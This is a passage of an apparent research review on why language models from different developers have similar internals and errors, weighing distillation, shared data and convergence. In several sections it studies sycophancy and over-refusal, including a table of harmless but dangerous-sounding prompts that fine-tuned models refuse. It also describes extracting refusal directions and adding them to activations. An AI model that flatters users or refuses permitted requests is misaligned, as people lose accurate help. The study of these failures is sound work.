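The linear identifiability theorem assumes that two models have equal outputs, which either distillation or shared training data can produce. Plover and Heron would have equal outputs if Plover copied Heron perfectly, or if both perfectly predicted the next token in the same corpus without either being trained on the other's outputs. Either way, the theorem implies a linear map between their final layers, so finding a good linear map is no evidence for distillation over shared training data.

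Distillation and shared training data predict different internals where a teacher and the corpus disagree. For example, Kestrel tends to treat questions about locks as requests for help with burglary. Before this habit has spread to web pages, a model trained on the web should learn to represent a question about a jammed lock near other household repairs, while a student of Kestrel should learn to represent it near requests it ought to refuse. If Plover's representation of lock questions matches Kestrel's better than it matches that of Osprey, the matched control, shared training data alone cannot easily explain the difference.

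The copying also has to cover the relevant inputs. If a student copied its teacher only on coding and reasoning, which were the main targets of the alleged distillation campaigns against Claude, the theorem implies nothing about how the student represents harmful requests.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are like two shadows of the same event, and a model that predicts either of them well enough would have to represent the event.

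Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence:

- **Task generality.** Each task and each piece of training data rules out some representations. A representation that works for a thousand tasks has to meet more constraints than one that works for ten, so there are fewer to choose from.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and will settle on different approximations. Large networks are more likely to reach it.
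- **Simplicity.** Networks tend to find simple ways of fitting their data, and this tendency may get stronger as they grow.

These arguments are plausible, but they are not proofs. The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation, but linear identifiability shows that many representations can produce exactly the same outputs. Constraints also make models more similar only if they push them in the same direction. Every major developer trains its chat models to refuse harmful requests, a shared task that should encourage a shared representation of harm. But developers disagree about which borderline requests to refuse, and no fact about the world settles the disagreement. These pressures therefore explain a shared harm direction better than a shared refusal boundary.

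"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wider range of tasks agreed more about which images were alike. It also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which items were alike. This is evidence against lineage as the only cause of similarity, because a vision model trained without any text cannot have copied a language model's answers. The paper acknowledges that differences between modalities may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

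### Similarity from a shared grammar

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive convergence from the structure of the training data. They invented pairs of languages in which each sentence is generated as a tree. Starting from a single symbol at the top, rules replace each symbol with two on the level below, until the bottom level gives the words. With four levels, every sentence has 16 words. The two languages in a pair share the rules for the upper levels, which represent meaning, but have separate rules and symbols for the lower levels, which represent grammar and vocabulary. Two sentences are translations of each other if they have the same upper tree.

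For these languages, the best possible method of predicting the next word is known exactly. It works up from the words seen so far to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next word. In artificial networks built to carry out one step of this calculation per layer, a sentence and its translation look different in the first layers, which handle words, most alike in the middle layers, which hold the shared upper symbols, and different again near the output. The middle layers never match perfectly, because the model still needs details of the particular language to choose the next word.

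Transformers trained on the invented languages showed the same pattern. The similarity was stronger when two languages shared more of the tree. It also appeared when the researchers trained one model only on language A and another only on language B. These two models shared no weights, sentences or words, and neither had a teacher. Their similarity must have come from the rules that generated both languages, which makes this a clear case of convergent learning.

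The theory also distinguishes similarity from alignment. Two representations are similar if each input has the same neighbours in both, and aligned if they use the same coordinates, so that a direction from one works unchanged in the other. In a model trained on two languages, alignment appeared only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed them. Convergence to similar representations therefore does not explain a refusal direction that works in another developer's model without any map between the two. Shared weights are the most likely cause.

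The theory also explains why similarity would grow with training data. With few examples, a transformer learns only the lower rules, which differ between the languages. It needs more data to learn the shared upper rules.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that languages share their upper levels exactly. Speakers of different languages do not divide the world into exactly the same concepts, and neither do different sources in one language. Whether a request is harmful depends partly on law and custom, so the upper levels of the tree for harm may differ between a corpus of American forum posts and one of Chinese textbooks.

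### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

Later tests of the platonic hypothesis have mostly narrowed it. Gröger and colleagues found that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but agree little on the overall arrangement of inputs, and they call their weaker version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain just one other car to match with a photograph of a car, so a vision model and a language model will both choose it as the nearest neighbour. With a million pictures, the vision model can pick a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model can pick a caption about the same make of car.

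The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

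In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) place these measures in a single mathematical ordering of agreement criteria, from weakest to strongest. The claim that models converge on one representation requires the strongest criterion, but most of the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Evidence that models agree about neighbours therefore doesn't settle whether they converge on one representation.

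This is another reason to test chat models on borderline requests. Even narrow versions of the convergence hypothesis allow that independently trained models could learn to distinguish questions about poison from questions about recipes. But if two models also classify the same questions about household chemicals as too risky, the evidence from images and text gives little reason to attribute the match to convergence.

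The results for language models alone are harder to interpret. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, compared 58 models and found that language models agreed with one another more than vision models did, with an average neighbour overlap of 0.56 for language and 0.50 for vision. They argue that models of every modality converge towards the structure of language. But their 29 language models came from only five families, and models in the same family often share training data. Even across families, overlapping web crawls could produce the same result. Their test for the direction of convergence found that vision models approach language slightly more than language models approach vision, by 0.010. However, their own synthetic experiments showed that a difference in how tightly the two sets of representations cluster can produce such a gap by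 itself.

Two studies also weaken the claim that similarity keeps growing with scale. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with newer language models and found that agreement with vision models had levelled off. Murphy and Brostow found that similarity between language model families increased up to about one billion parameters and then flattened. Most chat models are larger than that, so scale may add little to the similarity between two of them.

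### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most in the predicted effect of changing the student's random seed. If a student resembles its teacher only when both start from the same random weights, the shared-initialisation theorem is the likely explanation. If the resemblance persists when they start from different weights, the cause must work through outputs or data. Changing the teacher helps to separate those two. Under linear identifiability, a student should match whichever teacher it copies, while the platonic hypothesis gives no reason to expect a student to match its own teacher more closely than an equally capable model.

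A new corpus of the same kind should make little difference under any of the three. The table applies only if everything else stays the same.

| Change | Shared-initialisation theorem | Linear identifiability | Platonic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher:** the student learns from Osprey instead of Kestrel | Weights move towards Osprey's if the student started from the same weights | Final layer moves towards a linear match with Osprey's as the outputs become equal | Little change if both teachers are equally capable |
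| **Corpus:** new documents of the same kind | The guarantee holds for any text on which the teacher's training changed its outputs | Little change if both corpora lead to the same next-token probabilities | Little change if both describe the same world |
| **Seed:** one model starts from new random weights | The guarantee disappears | Final layers still match up to a linear map if the outputs are equal | Little change for large models, more for small ones |
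| **Scale:** larger models and more data | No prediction, and no guarantee between models of different sizes | No direct prediction, but a better fit to the same corpus should bring final layers closer | Similarity rises, though recent tests find that it levels off |

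## Comparisons of released models from different developers

The theories differ on what should happen when a model's teacher, corpus or random seed changes. Nobody can change these in a finished model, but researchers can compare released models to see which pairs are most alike. These comparisons show that similarity between different developers' models is common and varies by family. They cannot establish its cause, because two released models usually differ in data, architecture, size, age and post-training all at once.

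### Twenty-three open models in eight families

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They gave every model the same texts, such as 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and recorded the activations at the last token. For each pair of models, they computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other and averaged the results. Of their 276 pairs, 253 compare different models and 23 compare a model with itself.

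Scores on the Wikipedia passages ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The highest came from comparing Microsoft's Phi-4 with itself. That score is below 1 because the average includes comparisons between mismatched layers, such as the third and the thirtieth. The lowest came from two models in the same family, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. Pairs from the same family mostly scored higher than pairs from different families, but Gemma models generally scored low with other models.

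The averaging may explain some of Gemma's low scores, because a model whose early and late layers differ greatly will score low with any partner. The researchers therefore also matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, a method that gives identical models a score of 1. The two Gemma models still came last, at 0.288.

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models work together better by having pairs of models play games and write together. In one game, a model picked a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. Pairs at the top of the similarity range made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than pairs at the bottom. Similar pairs also wrote less varied stories and poems. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

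Potter and colleagues suggest that similarity reflects aspects of training that nobody can measure directly, such as overlapping data, and could be used to indicate them. That may help in choosing models to work together, but it doesn't help find the cause of similarity. Inferring shared training from similarity assumes that shared training is the cause, which is the same circular reasoning as in the "degree of distillation" score.

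### Activations and contributions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied two failures: repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating text, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not that opinion is right. They used sycophancy to measure how alike 23 base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families were, a different set from Potter and colleagues'.

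For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to separate sycophantic examples from others using as few hidden units as possible, which left 42 to 101 units per model. They reduced these units to a few main directions. To compare two models, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of directions in each model that rise and fall together most closely across the same examples. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

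They did this with two descriptions of each unit. One is its raw activation, the number the unit computes. The other is its contribution, the share of the layer's output that the unit supplies:

contribution = (*u* · *m*) / |*m*|²

where *m* is the total output of the layer's hidden units and *u* is the part that one unit adds. Suppose the total output is (4, 0). Unit 5 has an activation of 2 and adds (3, 0), while unit 900 has an activation of 10 and adds (1, 0). Unit 900 is five times as active, but its contribution is only 0.25 and unit 5's is 0.75.

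| Pairs compared | Raw activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| Different families | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| A base model and its own chat version | 0.754 | 0.798 |
| All pairs, using randomly chosen units | 0.222 | 0.233 |

Models from the same family are more alike on average than models from different companies, and this gap is much larger for raw activations (0.147) than for contributions (0.038). Even the smaller gap partly reflects copied weights, because ten of the 60 same-family pairs consist of a base model and the chat model trained from it. Leaving out those ten pairs lowers the same-family averages to about 0.60 for activations and 0.65 for contributions. Models from the same family are then hardly more alike in their contributions than models from different companies.

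The contributions of units seem similar across four companies' models when they flatter a user. This looks like convergence, but shared preference data could produce the same pattern, since people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Some of the match also comes from the method. The researchers chose each model's units for separating the same sycophantic examples from the same other examples, so any two sets should line up to some degree. Randomly chosen units did not have to meet this criterion, which makes 0.22 too low a baseline.

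### Architecture, size and a misleading label

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* concludes that architecture predicts similarity better than the developer or the source of the training data. It compared Qwen2 0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, which read text from left to right, with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. CKA in the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three left-to-right models and 0.013 to 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5.

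The design can't compare the effect of architecture with that of developer, because the four models come from four different companies. FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in its training data and objective. Neighbour overlap did not distinguish the two groups, whose ranges were 0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40. Nearly all current chat models read from left to right, so this difference in architecture could not explain why some of them resemble each other more than others do.

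In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between a student model and six possible teachers before any training between them. The student was a 1.5B Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Three teachers had the same size and weight lineage as the student, each further trained in mathematics, code or logic. Their similarity to the student stayed high through most layers and fell near the output. For the three larger teachers, which the paper calls "cross-family", similarity dropped sharply in the middle layers.

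The larger teachers were also Qwen models, so "cross-family" here means a different size and different post-training, not a different developer. One of the three, R1-Distill-7B, had learned from R1, as the student had. The comparison therefore doesn't show that similarity fades in the middle layers when the developer changes. The drop in similarity there could come from the separate weights, the difference in size or the different post-training. A difference in size doesn't always cause a drop, since the *LastOPD* comparison found a high CKA between the middle layers of two Qwen3 models of different sizes, although outsized dimensions may have inflated it.

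### Models that make the same mistakes

Outsiders cannot see the activations of closed models, but they can compare the models' answers. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) counts how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

The researchers used results from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, many of them fine-tuned by members of the public from other models. Stanford's Helm also includes closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers then estimated how much agreement between two models changes when the models share a company or an architecture, or when both are more accurate.

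| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both come from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

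On Hugging Face, models of similar size agreed more, and sharing a company or an architecture had a larger effect on agreement than accuracy did. On Helm, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared company. Kim and colleagues conclude that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differ.

Some of the increase could come from the questions that accurate models still get wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and ten of them contain a tempting wrong answer. When the models Heron and Plover get one of these ten wrong, each picks the tempting answer 90 per cent of the time. On the other questions they get wrong, they choose at random among the wrong options. If both models are weak and fail the same 50 questions, including all ten with a tempting answer, their wrong answers match about 43 per cent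 of the time. If both are stronger and fail only the same 12 questions, again including those ten, their wrong answers match about 73 per cent of the time. They choose among wrong answers exactly as before, but questions with a tempting answer now make up most of their failures. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would give the same correct answer, which the test would record as a shared mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

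Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted the agreement between each pair for tempting wrong answers. They used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match anyway. On average, the adjusted agreement was still above zero, the level expected by chance. Question difficulty probably explains part of the remaining agreement, because the adjustment assumes that the two models fail independently, whereas many models fail the same hard questions.

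The same study offers some evidence that shared mistakes depend on more than accuracy. The researchers collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair of models' answers together. If the combined file is hardly larger than one model's answers compressed alone, the two models write with many of the same patterns. Pairs that shared more of these patterns also shared more mistakes on the separate benchmarks, even when they were equally capable and their answers were equally close in meaning. The association was modest (a partial correlation of −0.216 between difference in patterns and shared mistakes) but appeared on all ten benchmarks. A student model could pick up habits of phrasing from its teacher, so this result mildly supports shared lineage as an explanation. However, the analysis did not control for developer or release date, and models from one company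 may share habits for other reasons.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.74 or 0.75 for each pair that included Gemini. Removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models probably knew from training barely changed the average correlation.

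These correlations are less impressive than they look, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. If two forecasters guess at random, with no relation to each other or to events, their errors have a correlation of

*V*(outcome) / (*V*(outcome) + *V*(forecast)),

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If the random forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, and the correlation is 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. Two forecasters with nothing in common could therefore match the result for GPT-4o and Claude. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research. Measuring how closely each model's errors match the human crowd's errors on the same 568 questions would be a fairer test.

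All three models overestimated how often events would happen, especially in technology, where their forecasts were too high by an average of 0.249. Human forecasts on technology questions that closed before ChatGPT's release were too high by 0.250. Across five subjects, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the earlier human forecasts. If the match is real, the models probably learned the bias from human writing, since people showed it before there were many chatbot answers to copy. But the match is uncertain because it rests on only five subjects and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

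Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons for the shared errors, and leaves it to future work to determine which is responsible.

### Accuracy, release date and synthetic data

On the leaderboards, more accurate models agree more in their mistakes. This trend fits convergent learning, since the platonic representation hypothesis predicts that good models end up alike regardless of who built them. More accurate models may also share more errors because they learn human writing more faithfully, including its common misconceptions.

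But the more accurate models are usually also newer, and newer models have had more opportunity to learn from other models. AI-written text has spread across the web since 2022, and most of the public post-training datasets written by OpenAI's models appeared after ChatGPT did. Two models released in 2025 are therefore more likely to share a teacher than two released in 2021. None of these studies measured how much synthetic data each model had learned from, so the link between a model's release date and its shared sources is inferred from other records.

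The best evidence would come from old and new models that are equally accurate, as a large model from 2022 and a small one from 2025 might be. Two of the old, large models should share as many mistakes as two of the new, small ones if accuracy drives agreement, but the new pair should share more if shared sources drive it.

Kim and colleagues come closest to this test in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their analysis of the models' errors against human ratings included a term for whether a model was its company's most recent. After they accounted for how closely each model agreed with the human ratings, being the most recent had no statistically significant effect. With only 20 models from five companies, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of age. The leaderboard analyses did not include release dates.

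Adjusting for accuracy also hides part of the effect of distillation, because developers distil from strong models to improve their own. Suppose Plover learns from Kestrel, and as a result becomes more accurate and picks up Kestrel's mistakes. A regression that holds accuracy fixed will attribute some of the new agreement to accuracy, although distillation caused both. If accuracy is left out, any convergence among good models will look like lineage. No choice of variables avoids both errors without information about what each model was trained on.

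These findings also concern answers, and models can give the same answers with different internals. Murphy and Brostow found that internal similarity between model families stopped rising at about one billion parameters, so larger models may share more mistakes without having more similar activations.

### Teachers that company names conceal

Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, made almost identical errors on Helm. Each model got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and when both were wrong, they chose the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. For comparison, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, one of which was probably built on the other, matched on 97 per cent of their shared errors. The Google and Writer models might share weights, one company might have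 been serving the other's model, or the leaderboard might have recorded the same answers twice. A regression that uses company names to identify related models would count these two as unrelated.

Other links are documented but don't show in the models' names. Ai2 trained the chat version of OLMo 2 partly on text written by GPT-4o. A study that compared it with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, would count them as two families, although OpenAI also made GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues included Qwen3.5 27B in their comparison. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 on Claude's outputs, the Qwen model would be related to any other model in the comparison that was also trained on Claude's outputs.

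Sharing a family name also does not necessarily mean that two models are closely related. They may have separate weights and come from different generations of training data, and the lowest score among Potter and colleagues' pairs came from within one family. When family members are alike, the cause could be their architecture or tokenizer as easily as their data, so a higher average score within families would be expected if either lineage or design mattered.

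### Pairs that share a model

The number of pairs in these studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each of Potter and colleagues' 23 models appears in 22 of the 253 pairs of different models. If Gemma 3 4B has some peculiarity that lowers its CKA with every other model, all 22 of its pairs will score low, and counting them as separate findings would overstate the evidence. A twenty-fourth model would add 23 pairs but only one new training history.

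Comparisons between pairs of models are not independent when the pairs share a model. Potter and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that includes a separate term for each language model, and Tieman and Markou did so by resampling whole models instead of pairs. Kim and colleagues' analysis of Hugging Face models treats 60,726 pairs from 349 models as independent observations. Its estimates may be about right, but its margins of error, such as 0.1 percentage points for the effect of shared architecture, are probably much too small.

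Models in the same family aren't independent of one another, so Potter and colleagues' sample contains about eight training histories for testing whether different developers' models converge. The number is lower if any of those developers used the same teacher model.

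## Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training

A chat model and the base model it came from share an architecture, a tokenizer, a pretraining corpus and starting weights. Differences between their internals must therefore come from post-training, so they are easier to interpret than differences between two chat models from different companies.

Developers most often use the same datasets and teacher models during post-training. A safety-relevant direction that appears only after post-training may therefore come from those datasets and teachers. If the base model already has the direction, it must come from the pretraining text, which contains human writing and, since late 2022, a growing amount of chatbot output.

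### The refusal direction in base models

A refusal direction is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. If the harmful requests average (5, 3) and the harmless ones average (1, 3), the direction is (4, 0). Its length, 4, is the distance between the two averages.

The calculation also works on a base model because it doesn't require the model to refuse anything. In that case, the difference may reflect any way the two sets of prompts differ, including subject matter and wording.

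Arditi and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction from a chat model was also present in the corresponding base model. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through both versions of four models and measured how closely the activations at the last token aligned with the chat model's direction. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that pretraining creates the representation and post-training repurposes it for refusal.

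Base models also refuse some requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base versions refused 48 per cent on average and the chat versions 90 per cent, while both refused about 3 per cent of harmless instructions. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model to the base models' activations raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88 per cent. In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's direction also controlled refusal in the base model. The researchers wrote that they had been wrong to assume that post-training taught refusal from scratch.

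### What post-training changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They extracted a refusal direction from each version of a model and compared the directions. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT, which Ai2 made by fine-tuning the same base model on the Tülu 3 instruction data.

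They then tested whether a direction from one version worked in another. They added it to the activations for 100 harmless prompts and counted the replies that began with a refusal. Without any added direction, the three models refused at most 1 per cent of these prompts.

| Model receiving the direction | Its own direction | Base model's direction | Tülu 3 SFT's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 59% | Same | Not reported |
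| Tülu 3 SFT | 100% | 85% | Same |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100% | 8% | 98% |

The base direction worked fairly well in the Tülu model and hardly at all in Meta's. On harmful prompts, the base direction barely changed either model's refusals. Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

The bottom row of the table also compares two developers. Ai2 and Meta post-trained the same base model separately, yet Ai2's direction worked in Meta's model almost as well as Meta's own. The two developers may have used data with a common source, but teaching the same skill to the same starting weights could also produce a match without any shared data. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The agreement between the two chat models was not simply inherited from the base model, though, because the base model's direction had little effect in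 Meta's model.

Du and colleagues found that another safety-relevant direction, for truthfulness, was very similar in the base, Tülu and Instruct models. They computed it by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. On six sets of statements, a classifier using the base model's direction came within four percentage points of the accuracy of one using the post-trained model's own direction. For statements about which country a city is in, the base model's direction was slightly more accurate on Instruct than Instruct's own, at 95.9 per cent against 94.7.

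This result makes it unlikely that post-training changed the coordinates of the whole activation space, since that would have moved the truthfulness direction too. The change is more specific to refusal. The result also means that when two companies' models represent truth alike, the similarity is more likely to come from pretraining than from shared post-training data.

### How both findings can be true

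Arditi and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations differ along the chat model's direction, while Du and colleagues tested whether they differ most along that direction. The activations can differ along that direction but differ more along another.

Suppose Plover's activations have two numbers. The first drives refusal and the second registers harmful subject matter.

| | Harmful requests, average | Harmless requests, average | Difference |
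|---|---|---|---|
| Base Plover | 2, 12 | 0, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Chat Plover | 10, 5 | 0, 5 | 10, 0 |

The chat direction can perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests in base Plover, which never had refusal training, even though the base and chat directions are nearly perpendicular (their cosine similarity is about 0.2, an angle of 79 degrees). Suppose individual prompts in base Plover stay within 0.5 of their group's average on the first number. Harmful requests then score between 1.5 and 2.5 along the chat direction, and harmless ones between −0.5 and 0.5.

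The example also shows why transfer works better from chat to base than from base to chat. Adding the chat vector to a harmless request in base Plover raises the first number from 0 to 10, five times the average for its own harmful requests. Adding the base vector to a harmless request in chat Plover raises it only to 2, which doesn't cause a refusal if chat Plover refuses only at 5 or above. Kissane and colleagues moved directions from chat to base, while Du and colleagues moved them from base to chat, so their results are compatible even though both studied Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

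Some of the difference may come from the method, because Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. If the best layer were, for example, 12 in the base model and 18 in the chat model, the two vectors would differ partly because activations change from layer to layer.

A more substantial reason is that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions, as *HARC* found. A base model has to distinguish a question about poison from one about cake, but it has only a weak tendency to refuse either. Subtracting averages therefore probably gives mostly a harm direction in the base model and more of a refusal direction in a chat model. This fits Llorente-Saguer's finding that post-training moved the harm direction fairly little in three of four model families.

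Because of this difference, similar representations of harm in Heron and Plover could come from pretraining, but similar directions for the decision to refuse would more likely come from post-training. The two models could have been post-trained on shared data or toward the same goal.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers also train chat models to play a particular character, the helpful assistant. Like refusal, this character corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

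The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role, with five versions of the instructions. A second model judged whether the replies were in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the replies that passed to get a vector. They also averaged the activations over replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is this normal average minus the mean of the vectors for fully acted roles.

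A principal component analysis of the role vectors gave the directions along which the characters differ most. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as an evaluator or a reviewer. The normal assistant lay close to the professional end, 3 per cent of the way in from the edge of the range, but nearer the middle on other components. The Assistant Axis and the first component pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

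The researchers measured how strongly each character aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these measurements between models. This let them compare the models without a map between their spaces.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Pairs that include Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Close to zero |

Gemma, Qwen and Llama come from different companies but share the main distinction between characters. Gemma differs from the other two in the finer distinctions, and it was also the outlier in several comparisons of released models. The assistants differ a little too. The traits closest to Gemma's assistant include calm and methodical, those closest to Qwen's include pensive and educational, and those closest to Llama's include strategic and patient.

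The first component could partly reflect how the characters write, so its high correlation is weaker evidence of a shared idea of "the assistant" than it seems. A model playing a bard writes very differently from one playing a reviewer, and any language model would represent such different texts differently. Running the same replies through an untrained network, or comparing simple features of the text, would show how much the writing style contributes.

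In one of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues fed replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B to its base version and repeated the analysis. The components were nearly identical to the chat version's. Because the base model only read these replies, the result shows that it distinguishes a bard's text from a reviewer's, as one would expect of a good text predictor, but not that it has an assistant character of its own.

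The second test is better evidence. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". As they added more of the axis, the completions described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious or spiritual purposes less often. Completions of "I would describe myself as" contained more words like "friendly" and "helpful".

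Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and to add the idea of being an AI later. This supports convergence, since nearly any large collection of human writing contains such characters, including consultants and coaches. It is less informative about the details of the character, such as how Gemma's assistant differs from Llama's, because post-training could easily have set those.

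### Different post-training from the same base model

Researchers can also study what post-training contributes by post-training one base model in several ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on example answers, on example answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called ORPO for the pairs.

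In all three base models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from plain examples and preference pairs were always more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the plain-example and preference-pair directions was 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 near the output. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers with plain examples or preference pairs, but rose gradually through the network with reasoning.

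Refusals of harmless requests varied just as much. The researchers used 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Base model | Before post-training | Plain examples | Examples with reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Two versions of Gemma with the same pretraining refused 0.8 and 36.0 per cent of these prompts, so pretraining alone doesn't determine which borderline requests a chat model refuses. If two developers' models refuse the same ones, their post-training is probably the reason.

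Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method and "not just data", but their design doesn't fully separate the two. The preference runs used 11,179 prompts, all from a safety dataset, while the others used 20,000, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the runs with reasoning also differed in their text and possibly in how much they learned from GPT-4o. The researchers don't report repeated runs with different seeds, so it's unclear how much the direction would vary between runs of the same method. Still, the main pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it held across three base models.

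The way the refusal direction is measured may contribute too. The prompts used to compute it came from Arditi and colleagues, whose harmless examples were from Alpaca. Two of the three training sets also contained thousands of Alpaca prompts, so after training, part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts could be the difference between unfamiliar and familiar ones. Developers have used Alpaca widely, so the same problem could affect other studies of refusal. If Heron and Plover were both trained on Alpaca and a researcher used it for the harmless prompts, their directions could match partly because those prompts were familiar to both models.

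### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of one base model with several kinds of post-training. Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes three variants. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning. The variants have different teacher models, and Ai2 has published their training data.

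In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the 7B models' answers were at each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used an embedding model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

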